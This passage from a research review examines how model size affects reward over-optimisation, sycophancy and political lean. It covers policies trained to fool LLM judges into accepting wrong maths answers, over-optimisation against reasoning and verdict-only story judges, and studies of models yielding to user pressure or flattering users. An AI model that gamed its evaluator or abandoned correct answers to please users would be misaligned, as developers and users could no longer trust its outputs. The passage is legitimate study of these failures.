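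Wang trained Qwen2.5 policies of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to solve school mathematics problems. The training used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that scores several answers to one prompt and rewards those that beat the group's average. The judges were off-the-shelf language models that received each problem and solution, but not the correct answer, and classified the solution as right or wrong.

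The outcome was a "fooled fraction", which is 0 if the judge accepts wrong answers as often as before training and 1 if it accepts all of them. The table gives the typical number of steps until this fraction reached 0.3, and the fraction's average over steps 101 to 150.

| Judge | Steps to 0.3, 0.5B policy | Steps to 0.3, 1.5B policy | Later level, 0.5B policy | Later level, 1.5B policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
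| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 14 | 17 | 0.975 | 0.965 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 19 | 34 | 0.834 | 0.802 |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 17 | 23 | 0.816 | 0.654 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 49 | 45 | 0.374 | 0.414 |

The larger policy took longer to exploit three of the four judges. With the 7-billion-parameter judge, the order depended on the threshold. The larger policy reached 0.5 in about 90 steps and the smaller one in an estimated 192, but most of these runs levelled off below 0.5, so small chance differences determined which ones crossed it. There was no clear difference at 0.3, or when Wang measured dose by KL distance.

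Differences between judges are much bigger than differences between policies. One comparison, chosen in advance, tested the two accounts against each other. The gap in the judge's favour was wider for the small policy with the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge than for the large policy with the 7-billion-parameter judge. Under the gap account, the small policy should therefore have taken at least as long to fool its judge, but it reached a fooled fraction of 0.3 about 2.6 times sooner.

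Each combination had only two to four runs, and the policies were very small by current standards. Training against the judges never clearly improved the policies' accuracy on new problems, so there was no initial rise in quality for over-optimisation to reverse. The experiment therefore measures how fast a policy exploits weaknesses that the judge had from the start.

### Short stories under two kinds of judge

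Raychev and colleagues varied both sizes over a wider range, and their results are the best support so far for the obvious guess. Using only Qwen3 models, they had a 32-billion-parameter gold judge label roughly 21,800 pairs of human-written stories, then trained judges of 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters on these labels. They used those judges to train policies of 0.6, 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters with online DPO.

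There were two kinds of judge at each size. Verdict-only judges output A or B immediately and were trained by supervised fine-tuning on the gold labels. Reasoning judges write out their reasoning before the verdict and were trained through GRPO, with a reward for correct verdicts.

At each training step, the policy wrote two stories for each of 192 prompts. The judge compared each pair twice, with the order swapped, and training dropped pairs if the two verdicts cancelled out. The judge never changed, so the policy could exploit the same faults throughout training. Most runs lasted about 460 steps.

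Every 10 steps, the gold judge compared stories from different stages and different runs, and Raychev and colleagues converted the results into Elo ratings, the rating system used in chess. These ratings use the Bradley-Terry formula in different units. A 100-point lead means winning 64% of comparisons, and a 400-point lead means winning 91%.

With a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, larger policies reached their highest gold rating earlier. The 8-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 130, the 4-billion-parameter policy around step 320, and the two smaller policies near the end of the run. The largest policy also had the highest peak of the four, so its early decline was not a failure to learn.

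The decline of the 4-billion-parameter policy was a clear case of over-optimisation. Between steps 320 and 460, its rating from the judge used to train it rose by 163 points, while its gold rating fell by 301. A fall of that size means the gold judge would prefer the step-320 version's story about 85% of the time.

With a verdict-only judge of the same size, gold ratings rose with policy size across the whole range, and the 8-billion-parameter policy peaked at step 450. The choice of judge therefore mattered more as the policy grew. The table shows how much higher the peak gold rating was with a verdict-only judge than with a reasoning judge. All judges in the table had 4 billion parameters.

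| Policy size | Lead of the verdict-only judge | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7B | 113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4B | 135 | 49 to 241 |
| 8B | 302 | 158 to 573 |

These intervals come from resampling the stored comparisons, so they leave out the variation from retraining the policies. Each row is based on one run per judge. Ratings can also change sharply between neighbouring snapshots. In one pair of runs with 4-billion-parameter policies, one rating rose from 414 to 542 between steps 450 and 460 while the other fell from 577 to 501. The exact step at which a rating peaks is therefore unreliable, though noise is less likely to explain a difference as large as 130 steps against 460.

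### Larger judges for the same policy

Raychev and colleagues also held the policy at 4 billion parameters and varied the size of the judge. With verdict-only judges, the peak gold rating rose from 1,488 with a 4-billion-parameter judge to 1,549 with 8 billion and 1,719 with 14 billion, so a larger judge still helped when it was more than three times the policy's size. Reasoning judges also improved with size overall, but the 8-billion-parameter one did slightly better than the 14-billion-parameter one, at 1,507 against 1,451.

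Two other experiments also showed benefits from using a reward model larger than the policy. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes training a 7-billion-parameter policy with reward models of 7 to 72 billion parameters. The largest gave the best results on a chat benchmark, while the smallest tended to push the policy toward longer answers. Hou and colleagues saw better reasoning with a 32-billion-parameter reward model than with a 9-billion-parameter one, but the smaller model gave clearly better results on a test of general chat quality, possibly because the larger one had fitted noise in the preference data.

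Combining the two sweeps for reasoning judges suggests a pattern.

| Policy | Reasoning judge | Judge size divided by policy size | Step of highest gold rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 4B | 0.5 | about 130 |
| 4B | 4B | 1 | about 320 |
| 4B | 8B | 2 | 460 |
| 1.7B | 4B | 2.4 | near the end |
| 4B | 14B | 3.5 | 440 |
| 0.6B | 4B | 6.7 | near the end |

The peak comes early only where the judge is no larger than the policy. This looks like the gap account, which Wang's results contradicted. Wang barely tested judges smaller than the policy, so both could be right in their own range. But Gao and colleagues' reward models were sometimes hundreds of times smaller than the policy, and the peak still didn't move. The bottom four rows also don't show real peaks, because their ratings were highest at or near the last step and may still have been rising.

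### The more accurate judge is often the worse teacher

On fixed, human-written stories, reasoning judges agreed with the gold labels more often than verdict-only judges at every size. However, policies trained with verdict-only judges reached the higher peak in seven of eight matched comparisons, by an average of 126 points across all eight. They also lost less between their peak and the end of the run, 60 points compared with 130 for policies trained with reasoning judges.

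Raychev and colleagues used seven checkpoints of a single 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge to train policies. Here too, a less accurate judge trained a better policy than a more accurate one. The less accurate checkpoint, from step 250, had 79.2% accuracy, and the other, from step 300, had 82.3%.

A short calculation shows how accuracy can mislead. Let $\Delta$ be the policy's log-probability margin for the better story over the worse one, measured relative to the initial policy. The DPO loss is $-\log\sigma(\beta\Delta)$ if the judge is right and $-\log\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$ if it is wrong, where $\sigma$ is now the logistic function. The difference between the two losses is exactly $\beta\Delta$, so a wrong verdict changes the gradient by

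$$\beta\,\nabla\Delta$$

The effect of a judge's errors depends on which pairs it gets wrong. If a judge errs at random on 20% of pairs, its errors push the policy in many directions and partly cancel. If an equally accurate judge makes all its errors by favouring one stock phrase, every error pushes the policy the same way, which is much more dangerous. Raychev and colleagues did not have the data to check whether this explains their reversal.

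The results also don't show that reasoning itself caused the worse results, because the two kinds of judge differed in training method as well as format. The gold judge may also favour judges similar to itself. It is a verdict-only Qwen3 model, like the judges that did better, and they may share preferences that human readers don't have.

A small follow-up provides some support for this suspicion. Raychev and colleagues used a different Qwen3 model, with 235 billion parameters, to compare 80 pairs of stories from the peaks of four runs, all with 4-billion-parameter policies. The table shows its verdicts alongside the win rate implied by the gap in gold ratings.

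| Size of the training judges | Win rate implied by gold ratings | Win rate under the second judge | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 69% | 17 of 40 (43%) | 28.5% to 57.8% |
| 14B | 82% | 25 of 40 (63%) | 47.0% to 75.8% |

In both rows, the implied rate is above the second judge's entire interval. The comparison is rough because the second judge had different instructions and judged each pair only once. But on this evidence, the advantage of verdict-only judges is probably smaller than the gold ratings suggest.

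### What a doubling buys

Raychev and colleagues fitted one formula to all 16 combinations of policy size, judge size and judge type, using the average of each run's five highest gold ratings as the outcome variable.

| Kind of judge | Points per doubling of the policy | Points per doubling of the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict-only | 176 | 136 |
| Reasoning | 119 | 116 |

The formula explains 95% of the variation, but it has six coefficients for 16 data points, so a close fit was likely. The two columns also measure different things. Every policy in the judge sweep started as the same 4-billion-parameter model, so the gain per doubling of the judge must come from training. A larger policy writes better stories before any tuning, so the gain per doubling of the policy includes that initial advantage. The fit therefore does not support the idea that larger policies benefit more from preference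 tuning, and it is compatible with the smaller gains that Gao and colleagues and Hou and colleagues found.

A policy can also earn a high gold rating despite an obvious defect. In the run with a 4-billion-parameter policy and a verdict-only judge of the same size, 94% of the stories at the peak gold rating began with the same line. Anyone reading the whole collection would notice this, but the gold judge compares two stories at a time for a single prompt, so it can't detect repetition across prompts. A developer who stopped training at the peak to avoid over-optimisation would still have a policy with this side effect.

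### Do the results conflict?

Gao and colleagues found that a larger policy peaks at about the same KL distance as a smaller one, while Raychev and colleagues found that, under reasoning judges, it peaks after far fewer training steps. These results could both hold if larger policies cover more KL distance per step. If the square root of KL distance grows in proportion to steps, the 8-billion-parameter policy would have to move about 2.5 times as fast as the 4-billion-parameter one.

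This is the simplest way to reconcile them, but the little evidence available suggests the opposite. Gao and colleagues' larger policy moved more slowly under PPO, and Rafailov and colleagues' larger models ended up at smaller KL distances under offline methods. Raychev and colleagues can't test this explanation with their own records because earlier processing smoothed some of the saved KL values, and a few are negative, which is impossible for a true KL distance.

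The effect seems to depend on the type of judge, because the early peak of the 8-billion-parameter policy disappeared when the judge gave only a verdict. A large policy is evidently not enough to cause early over-optimisation. Gao and colleagues' reward models resemble verdict-only judges because they produce a score without writing any reasoning first. Policy size may have little effect on the peak with such judges and a large effect with reasoning judges, in which case the findings don't conflict. But the verdict-only runs ended before any clear decline, so they don't show that policies of different sizes would peak at the same point.

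The training methods differ as well. Gao and colleagues ran PPO without a KL penalty, and PPO uses the size of each score. Online DPO uses only the verdict on which response is better, so a narrow win counts as much as a clear one. Its loss also pulls the model toward the initial policy. In a separate sweep with a judge that gave only verdicts, weakening that pull by lowering $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.002 raised the peak gold rating from 357 to 1,122 points, so those runs were evidently limited by too little optimisation rather than too much. Raychev and colleagues did not try PPO, so how much the training method contributed is unknown.

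A wider range of sizes probably doesn't explain the difference in results. Gao and colleagues' policies differed in size by a factor of five, while the peak in Raychev and colleagues' runs moved from step 320 to step 130 when model size doubled. But models with similar parameter counts can differ in ability. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model is far more capable than a GPT-3 model of similar size, and if there is a threshold of ability like the one in the merging task, the older models may have been well below it.

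Every peak here comes from a single gold judge's scores. If that judge gives low scores to the style that reasoning judges encourage, a policy that learns the style quickly will seem to over-optimise early, whether or not its stories get worse. Raychev and colleagues saved stories from every tenth step, so people could compare the 8-billion-parameter policy's stories from steps 130 and 460 without any new training.

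## Policy size and sycophancy

Sycophancy is easier to score than the quality of a short story because it doesn't require a gold judge. The experimenter puts a user's view in the prompt and counts how often the policy adopts it. Several such tests have found that larger models are more sycophantic. Preference tuning might increase sycophancy more steeply in larger policies, or they might already be more sycophantic when tuning begins.

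### Agreement that grew with size

In 2022 Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic gave models of up to 52 billion parameters a user's short biography and opinions, then asked which of two positions the model supported. The questions covered politics, philosophy and natural language processing research. Larger models agreed with the user more often. The amount of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) a model had received, including none, made little difference.

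Later papers describe the effect of RLHF slightly differently. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) says that RLHF neither added to the agreement nor removed it. *Simple Synthetic Data Reduces Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2023) says in one place that RLHF increased sycophancy, and in another that it didn't reduce sycophancy and sometimes increased it. On either account, the clear trend was that larger models were more sycophantic, even before any RLHF. There was little sign that their sycophancy also rose faster with more RLHF.

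The flat result applies to agreement with opinions, but not to every kind of sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues later followed a 52-billion-parameter assistant from the same Anthropic work through reinforcement learning. As training progressed, it became more likely to tailor its feedback on a text to whether the user liked the text, and to change factual answers to suit the user. Its tendency to repeat users' mistakes showed no clear trend. The study tracked only one policy size, so its results don't establish whether these trends depend on size.

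Wei and colleagues put the same three sets of questions to Google's PaLM models, which had only been pretrained. Agreement with the user rose by 19.8% from 8 to 62 billion parameters, and by another 10.0% from 62 to 540 billion. When the researchers removed the user's opinion from the prompt, the models did not particularly favor the answers that would have matched it.

Wei and colleagues also tested Flan-PaLM, the same models after instruction tuning, which is supervised fine-tuning on many tasks phrased as instructions. At 8 billion parameters, instruction tuning raised agreement by 26.0%, more than increasing the model size from 8 to 62 billion did. If they had compared PaLM only with an assistant that had undergone both instruction tuning and preference tuning, they could easily have attributed this rise to preference tuning.

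They saw no obvious reason for sycophancy to grow with size, but suggested that larger models may be better at working out which option matches the user's opinion. A small model that can't connect a conservative biography with the conservative option will pick more or less at random and agree with the user about half the time, so it will not appear sycophantic. Some of the increase in sycophancy with size could therefore be due to better reading comprehension.

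### False sums and a remedy that needed a large model

Opinion questions have no right answer, so Wei and colleagues also wrote 2,500 false addition statements, such as 1 + 1 = 956446. With no user opinion in the prompt, every Flan-PaLM model except the smallest rejected these statements nearly every time. But when the user claimed to agree with a false statement, models of all sizes, including the one with 540 billion parameters, tended to agree with it too.

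As a remedy, they built training examples in which a claim's truth was unrelated to the user's opinion of it. They turned labelled examples from 17 public datasets into true or false claims and added a user who agreed or disagreed at random. Each model trained only on claims it had judged correctly without the user's opinion. After 1,000 steps, agreement with the user on the opinion questions fell by 4.7% to 10.0%, depending on the model. The larger models judged the false sums with nearly perfect accuracy, whether or not the user agreed with the statement.

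The 8-billion-parameter model instead began agreeing with every false sum. Wei and colleagues think it was too small to tell true claims from false ones, so many claims passed the filter only because the model guessed correctly. Training on those claims would not teach it to ignore the user. The filter mattered for larger models too, since the 62-billion-parameter model behaved erratically without it.

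This was supervised training, but it is a clear example of one recipe having opposite effects at different sizes. Preference-tuning examples that reward correcting the user may likewise help only policies that can recognise the error.

### OpenAI's base models did not follow the trend

Sycophancy before tuning did not always grow with model size. Yao and colleagues recount that a researcher who writes as nostalgebraist reran the natural language processing questions on OpenAI's base models in 2023. The base models had little or no sycophancy, and it did not grow with size. For example, davinci sided with the user 53.7% of the time, where 50% is chance. Only OpenAI's later instruction-tuned models clearly agreed with the user.

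Two differences in method might have explained the conflict with Anthropic's result. First, Anthropic's prompt ended with the assistant starting a sentence about which answer it believed was best, and the rerun left this out. Adding it raised davinci's rate to 56.7% and lowered the rate for davinci-002, a newer base model, from 53.5% to 52.6%. Second, the rerun averaged the probability of the agreeing answer, while Anthropic counted how often that answer was more likely. Counting Anthropic's way gave very similar results. An OpenAI employee reported a rate of 56.7% for the base version of GPT-4.

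Another suspicion was that Anthropic's models with zero steps of RLHF had already learned to imitate a helpful assistant, but an Anthropic author said they had not. The disagreement was never resolved, and the most likely remaining explanation is a difference in pretraining text.

Results from newer base models also suggest that size is not the main factor. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) put questions from the same Anthropic collection to three pretrained models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, and all three agreed with the user 71% or 72% of the time. These small models agreed with the user much more than the base version of GPT-4 did, though the comparison with OpenAI's models is rough because the scoring was different.

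### One stage at a time

Yang and colleagues studied which training stage makes a model sycophantic. They tested SmolLM3 (3 billion parameters), OLMo 3 (7 billion) and Tülu 3 (8 billion), whose developers have published checkpoints from each stage. SmolLM3's preference tuning used a method related to DPO, and the other two used DPO. OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 then went through reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers can be checked automatically.

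One of their tests challenged correct answers to math and medical questions with increasingly elaborate rebuttals. A second used the Anthropic opinion questions. The third scored personal advice for unearned validation, vagueness and acceptance of the user's framing. The table gives the percentage sycophancy rate after each stage.

| Test | Model | Pretrained | Supervised | Preference-tuned | Final |
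|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up correct answers | SmolLM3 | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| | OLMo 3 | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| | Tülu 3 | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Agrees with opinions | SmolLM3 | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| | OLMo 3 | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| | Tülu 3 | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| Flatters in personal advice | SmolLM3 | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| | OLMo 3 | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
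| | Tülu 3 | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

In every row, the supervised model's score was already at least 92% of the preference-tuned model's. Preference tuning raised sycophancy in four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points, but the average change across all nine was only about 0.3 points. The biggest late jump, OLMo 3's rise from 81.8% to 93.5% on opinions, came after preference tuning ended.

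The 92% figure may understate the importance of preference tuning, because these rates are close to their ceiling. On opinions, supervised tuning raised Tülu 3's rate by 12.7 points and preference tuning raised it by another 7.2. In log-odds, the two increases are almost the same, at 0.77 and 0.72. But converting to log-odds can't turn the falls in the other rows into rises, so preference tuning does seem to increase sycophancy in some cases and reduce it in others.

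Yang and colleagues also looked for the source in the training data. They found a direction in each model's internal activations that was associated with sycophantic answers, then measured how strongly each dataset activated it. Supervised and preference data activated it about equally on average in two of the three families, but the supervised stage used between 7 and 43 times as many examples. In every family, the four datasets that activated it most strongly were supervised.

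The amount of data used in each training stage isn't a very good guide to how much that stage contributed to sycophancy. DPO learns from the difference between the preferred and the rejected answer, and in all three families the preferred answer activated the sycophancy direction more than the rejected one did. Yang and colleagues also acknowledge that much of the supervised data came from commercial models that had themselves been preference-tuned. Preference tuning may therefore have contributed indirectly to the supervised models' sycophancy.

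### The same stage in the same model, with a larger effect

Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, found that DPO had a much bigger effect on the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3. They used 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model in the study answered correctly, and challenged each answer with 11 different messages, from a mild "Are you sure?" to a demand that the model admit its mistake. The supervised model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time, which rose to 32% after DPO.

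Yang and colleagues saw a rise of only 3.3 points on their pushback test. Their starting rate was much higher, but that does not explain the difference, because the log-odds rose by 0.14 in their study and by 1.24 in Blank and colleagues' study. The tests probably measure different things. Yang and colleagues' rebuttals escalated from a simple objection to justifications and citations, while Blank and colleagues' messages were brief and at most claimed the backing of a textbook, an expert or unnamed research. DPO may mostly have made OLMo 3 more likely to give way when the user simply asserts that it is wrong.

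The cause was the choice of models that wrote the training answers. In half of OLMo 3's preference data, Qwen3-32B wrote every preferred answer and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote every rejected one. On Blank and colleagues' test, the larger Qwen model was 22.5 times as sycophantic as the smaller one. Training on this half alone gave a sycophancy rate of 35%, compared with 12% for the supervised model. Training with the preferred and rejected answers swapped gave 0.6%. Across 15 pairs of answer-writing models, the log ratio of the two models' sycophancy rates explained 76% of the variation in the tuned policy's rate.

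Hardly any of the training examples looked sycophantic. Preferred and rejected answers agreed with the user about equally often. When exactly one answer in a pair endorsed a false premise, it was the preferred one only 10.6% of the time. The labels in this dataset favoured correcting the user, but sycophancy still rose. Shapira and colleagues attribute such increases to labels that favour agreement, which can't explain the increase here.

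The size of the models that wrote the answers affected how sycophantic the policy became, while the policy itself had 7 billion parameters throughout. Developers often prefer a larger model's answers because they are better, but a policy can learn the larger model's tendency to give in to users along with its quality. The effect grew with the number of comparisons, and the policy needed at least 75,000 to become as sycophantic as the released DPO checkpoint. Blank and colleagues tuned only policies of 7 and 8 billion parameters, so nobody knows whether a larger policy would become sycophantic faster.

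### Gap, push and flip

A model's rate of changed answers depends on how strongly the user influences it and on how firmly it held the answer to begin with. Yao and colleagues separated the two. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a suggestion such as "I think the answer is B", and read off the probability of each option. Their first quantity is the gap between the model's own answer and the suggested one:

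$$\text{gap} = \log p(\text{own answer}) - \log p(\text{suggested answer})$$

A gap of 2 means that the model's own answer is about 7.4 times likelier than the suggested one. The push is how much of the gap the suggestion removes:

$$\text{push} = \text{gap without the suggestion} - \text{gap with it}$$

A flip occurs when the suggested answer becomes the most likely one, so the push must be at least as large as the original gap.

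Suppose a pretrained model answers five questions correctly, with gaps of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and a user's suggestion has a push of 2.5 on each. If no third option interferes, the first two answers flip, a rate of 40%. Suppose tuning then doubles every gap, to 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, and leaves the push at 2.5. Only the first answer flips, so the rate halves even though the user has as much influence as before. The push could rise to 3.9 without flipping another answer. On a benchmark that counts flips, the tuned model would appear much less sycophantic.

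Real models behave much like this. Yao and colleagues tested 13 checkpoints of 7 or 8 billion parameters, from five model families, on four sets of questions. Post-training made the typical gap between a model's first and second choices 2 to 20 times as large, but accuracy did not rise to match. When the suggestion came before the question, tuned models changed their answers less often than their base models, even though the suggestion's push was no smaller.

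All the pretrained models were already swayed by such suggestions. They ranked sources in much the same order as the tuned models, giving a professor more weight than a stranger who is usually wrong. The direction matched in 196 of 200 comparisons between a base model and its released descendant. Some of this is not really deference, though, since merely mentioning that B was one of the options had between half and all of the effect of a professor's endorsement.

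When the user replied to a correct answer with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the base models usually kept the answer, even when their confidence in it was fairly low. The released models gave up more than half of their low-confidence answers, and between 6% and 52% of the fifth in which they had the most confidence. They changed their answers even more often when the user suggested a different one. Averaged over all questions, tuned models followed the user's suggestion 12% to 52% of the time when it came with the question, and 61% to 100% when it came in a reply to the model's answer.

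Deference to a claim in the prompt seems to come from pretraining, and giving way in conversation from later training, though not necessarily from preference tuning. Tülu 3 gave way most after supervised fine-tuning, and DPO reduced the tendency, while in OLMo 2 it grew at every stage. Yang and colleagues and Blank and colleagues both found that the rate rose at the DPO stage in OLMo 3 but fell in Tülu 3. Since three different tests show that the direction varies between models, DPO is very unlikely to have a fixed effect on giving way, and the preference data are a more likely cause.

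Neither stage-by-stage study isolates the effect of size on preference tuning. Yang and colleagues tested only one model size per family. Yao and colleagues tested larger versions of Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, up to 72 billion parameters, but only before any tuning and after all of it. Larger base models were only slightly firmer. A 70-billion-parameter Llama base model had a smaller typical gap than the 8-billion-parameter assistant (3.5 versus 5.0). The push did not shrink with size in either the base models or the assistants, but larger models gave the professor more weight relative to the user.

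### When tuning helps large models and hurts small ones

De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans (2026), in *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models*, varied both model size and tuning on a larger scale. They tested 56 models of 0.3 to 32 billion parameters, including 23 pretrained models paired with their finished assistant versions. Each prompt offered a true and a false answer. Across all the models, 55% of answers flipped when an expert endorsed the false one, and 17% flipped when a very unsure user did. Fewer than 1% flipped when the prompt included information about the user but no endorsement.

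The comparison uses each model's flip rate under whichever form of pressure affected it most. The assistant was more robust in 17 of the 23 pairs, and five of the six exceptions had 4 billion parameters or fewer. Above 7 billion parameters, the assistants were clearly more robust. Below that size, they had no consistent advantage. Tuning typically raised the flip rate by 42 points in the small models it hurt and lowered it by 9 points in those it helped.

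This is the best evidence that size changes how training affects sycophancy. Because the effect changes direction, it is also unlikely to be an artefact of percentages. De Marez and colleagues explain most of it with the same two quantities that Yao and colleagues use, under different names. From the smallest to the largest model in a family, the typical gap grew by 7.7 in the assistants and by 2.9 in the pretrained models. Larger assistants were also slightly less open to pressure. In models with 2 billion parameters or fewer, tuning added little to the gap and made the models more open to pressure.

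The assistants had been through all of their developers' post-training, so supervised fine-tuning alone could account for the whole reversal. Only the OLMo 2 family had separate supervised and DPO checkpoints, and De Marez and colleagues did not analyse those stages individually.

Their result also conflicts with one from Blank and colleagues, who found that larger released models often gave in more than smaller ones. This may be because model size affects responses to a false claim inside a single prompt differently from responses to a challenge after the model has answered. Yao and colleagues found that training stage also affects the two differently.

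### Holding a position in a debate

*Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (Hong, Byun and colleagues, 2025) provides the most quoted evidence that larger models resist user pressure better. Its benchmark, SYCON Bench, includes a debate test in which the model must defend an assigned position for five rounds while the user keeps disagreeing. On a measure of how long they held out, Qwen2.5 assistants scored 0.83 at 7 billion parameters, 3.65 at 14 billion and 4.90 at 72 billion. Llama assistants scored 2.44 at 8 billion and 4.85 at 70 billion.

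Hong and colleagues also ran the pretrained versions, with example conversations in the prompt so that they would behave like assistants. The table shows how often a model that had defended its position in the first round did so again in the second.

| Model | Pretrained | Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 71% | 15% |
| Llama, 8B | 94% | 45% |
| Gemma 2, 9B | 92% | 86% |
| Qwen2.5, 14B | 100% | 98% |
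| Llama, 70B | 100% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5, 72B | 89% | 100% |

Tuning seems to have done great damage to the two smallest models and almost none to the largest. For Llama, however, tuning could have had an equal effect on the 70-billion-parameter model that doesn't show because its scores are so close to 100%. The fall from 94% to 45% is 2.9 in log-odds. If the 70-billion-parameter base model held its position 99.95% of the time, the same shift would bring it to about 99%, which is what Hong and colleagues observed. The test's 100 debate questions are too few to distinguish 99.95% from 100%. The Qwen results are stronger evidence that the effect depends on size, because tuning lowered the rate at 7 billion parameters and raised it at 72 billion.

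Another weakness of the debate test is that its prompt tells the model to maintain the assigned position, so a larger assistant might do better just because it follows instructions better. *FIGS* (2026) adds that the user repeats the same objection word for word and never gives a valid reason, so a model that ignores every objection, valid or not, would get full marks. According to *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), benchmarks of this kind each fix the number of turns, the wording of the pushback and whether the user names an answer, although these choices can affect the result. Blank and colleagues did vary whether the user names an answer, and found that naming a wrong one made every model more sycophantic but mostly preserved their ranking.

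SYCON Bench's other two tests show much smaller benefits from size. In one, the user's questions assume a stereotype, and the model should challenge it. The Qwen assistants' scores rose only from 0.72 to 1.32 between 7 and 72 billion parameters, and at each size the pretrained model scored higher than the assistant. Tuning lowered the Llama models' scores by 0.68 points at 8 billion parameters and 0.60 at 70 billion, so the larger model lost almost as much as the smaller one. In the other test, the questions contain false factual assumptions, and tuning helped Qwen slightly at all three sizes. The large interaction between size and tuning in the debate table therefore seems specific to debates.

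Size also leaves much of the variation between models from different families unexplained. *SyPS* (2026) measured how much social cues in the prompt changed models' answers. The largest model, with 70 billion parameters, was the least sensitive on average, but sensitivity varied widely among models with 7 to 14 billion parameters.

### A strong correlation from six models

*SycoPhantasy* (Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai, 2026) reports an even stronger benefit from size. Six vision-language models, which take both images and text, scored how well 173,810 computer-generated portraits matched written descriptions of fantasy characters. A judgment counted as sycophantic if it gave at least 70 points out of 100 but cited little of the evidence in the description. The rate of sycophantic judgments fell from 22.3% in a model with 450 million parameters to 6.0% in one with 7 billion, and it correlated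 with the logarithm of model size at −0.96.

That figure depends heavily on the smallest model. Without it, the published rates for the other five give a correlation of about −0.71, which could easily be chance with so few models. Two models with 7 billion parameters had rates of 10.5% and 6.0%, a difference almost as large as any among the five. All six models were instruction-tuned and came from different developers, so the study does not compare training stages.

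There is also no user here for the model to agree with. The model might give a high score on little evidence because it grades leniently, grades carelessly or perceives images poorly. These results are useful for choosing a small model as an automatic judge, but they provide little information about whether larger policies defer more to people.

### Where size and preference tuning meet

The table sorts the findings by the behaviour each test measured. Its last column covers preference tuning alone, for the studies that separated it from other training.

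| Behaviour | Sizes | Larger models | Preference tuning alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing with opinions | Up to 540B | More agreement in Anthropic's models and PaLM, but not in OpenAI's base models | Little change up to 52B in Anthropic's models; 0 to 7 points more at 3B to 8B |
| Accepting a false claim in the prompt | 0.3B to 72B | Assistants flip less, mainly because they are firmer | Not tested across sizes |
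| Giving up a correct answer when challenged | 0.6B to 32B | Often more common in larger released models | Up in OLMo, down in Tülu 3 and SmolLM3 |
| Dropping an assigned debate position | 7B to 72B | Assistants hold out longer | Not separated from other training |
| Praising an image without evidence | 0.45B to 8B | Less common | Not tested |

In the first row, any trend with size was already present before preference tuning. For the other behaviours, the direction of the trend depends on the test, and most of the evidence comes from finished assistants. Averaging these rows into a single answer on whether larger models are more sycophantic would be a mistake.

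To test whether preference tuning raises sycophancy more in larger policies, researchers need supervised and preference-tuned checkpoints at several sizes, all trained with the same recipe. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) modifies DPO for models from 7 to 32 billion parameters, adding a penalty that discourages each model from basing its preference between two answers on sycophancy. The penalty reduced sycophancy across that range without any change to the preference data. However, this result doesn't show whether ordinary DPO raises sycophancy more at one size than at another.

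If such checkpoints showed a smaller rise in sycophancy in the larger policy, DPO might have increased that policy's tendency to yield to users by less than the small policy's. Or it might have increased both equally, with the larger policy's stronger preference for its own answers hiding the effect. To tell these apart, researchers could measure how strongly each policy prefers its own answer and how far the user shifts that preference, both at the supervised checkpoint and at several points during DPO. Every policy would also have to train on the same pairs of answers, because Blank and colleagues found that the models that write the answers largely determine the outcome at 7 billion parameters.

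## Policy size and stated views

A policy model that supports a higher minimum wage may be echoing the user, or it may give everyone the same answer. Experimenters can distinguish the two with paired prompts, asking the question once with no information about the user and again after a short biography of the user. Suppose the model supports the increase 60% of the time with no biography, 80% after a progressive biography and 40% after a conservative one. The 60% measures its stated view, and the 20-point shifts measure its sycophancy. Tuning could change either one without changing the other.

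*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* uses biographies to describe a person for the model to imitate, which tests how well the model can imitate someone rather than whether it defers to the user. The results below from that study come from prompts with no biography.

### A German voting guide

In *Large Means Left*, Exler, Schutera and colleagues (2025) gave seven openly available models the 38 statements from the Wahl-O-Mat, an official German tool that compares voters' opinions with party positions. They presented the statements in German and in English and asked for "Yes", "Neutral" or "No". They then built an imaginary parliament from each model's match with five parties and calculated its average position, where 0 is the centre and 100% is the far left. The average was 9% for models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, 14% for those with 32 billion, and 22% for those with 70 billion.

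Two of the comparisons each compare models from the same family, and the published match scores imply a rise from about 11% to 19% in Llama 2 and from 13% to 24% in Llama 3. The small-model average also includes Mistral 7B, which answered "Neutral" to all but three of the English statements. Without Mistral 7B, that average would be about 12%.

*Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) also reports that left-leaning answers appear to increase with size, though answers in Turkish, Slovenian and Romanian were more centrist or right-leaning than those in English. Both studies compare released models, which can differ in data and training recipe as well as size. Neither study measures the models' political lean before tuning or how much tuning changed it. Larger reward models leaned further left in Fulay and colleagues' experiments, so preference tuning could contribute to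 the trend, but pretraining alone could also produce it.

### How guessing makes a model look moderate

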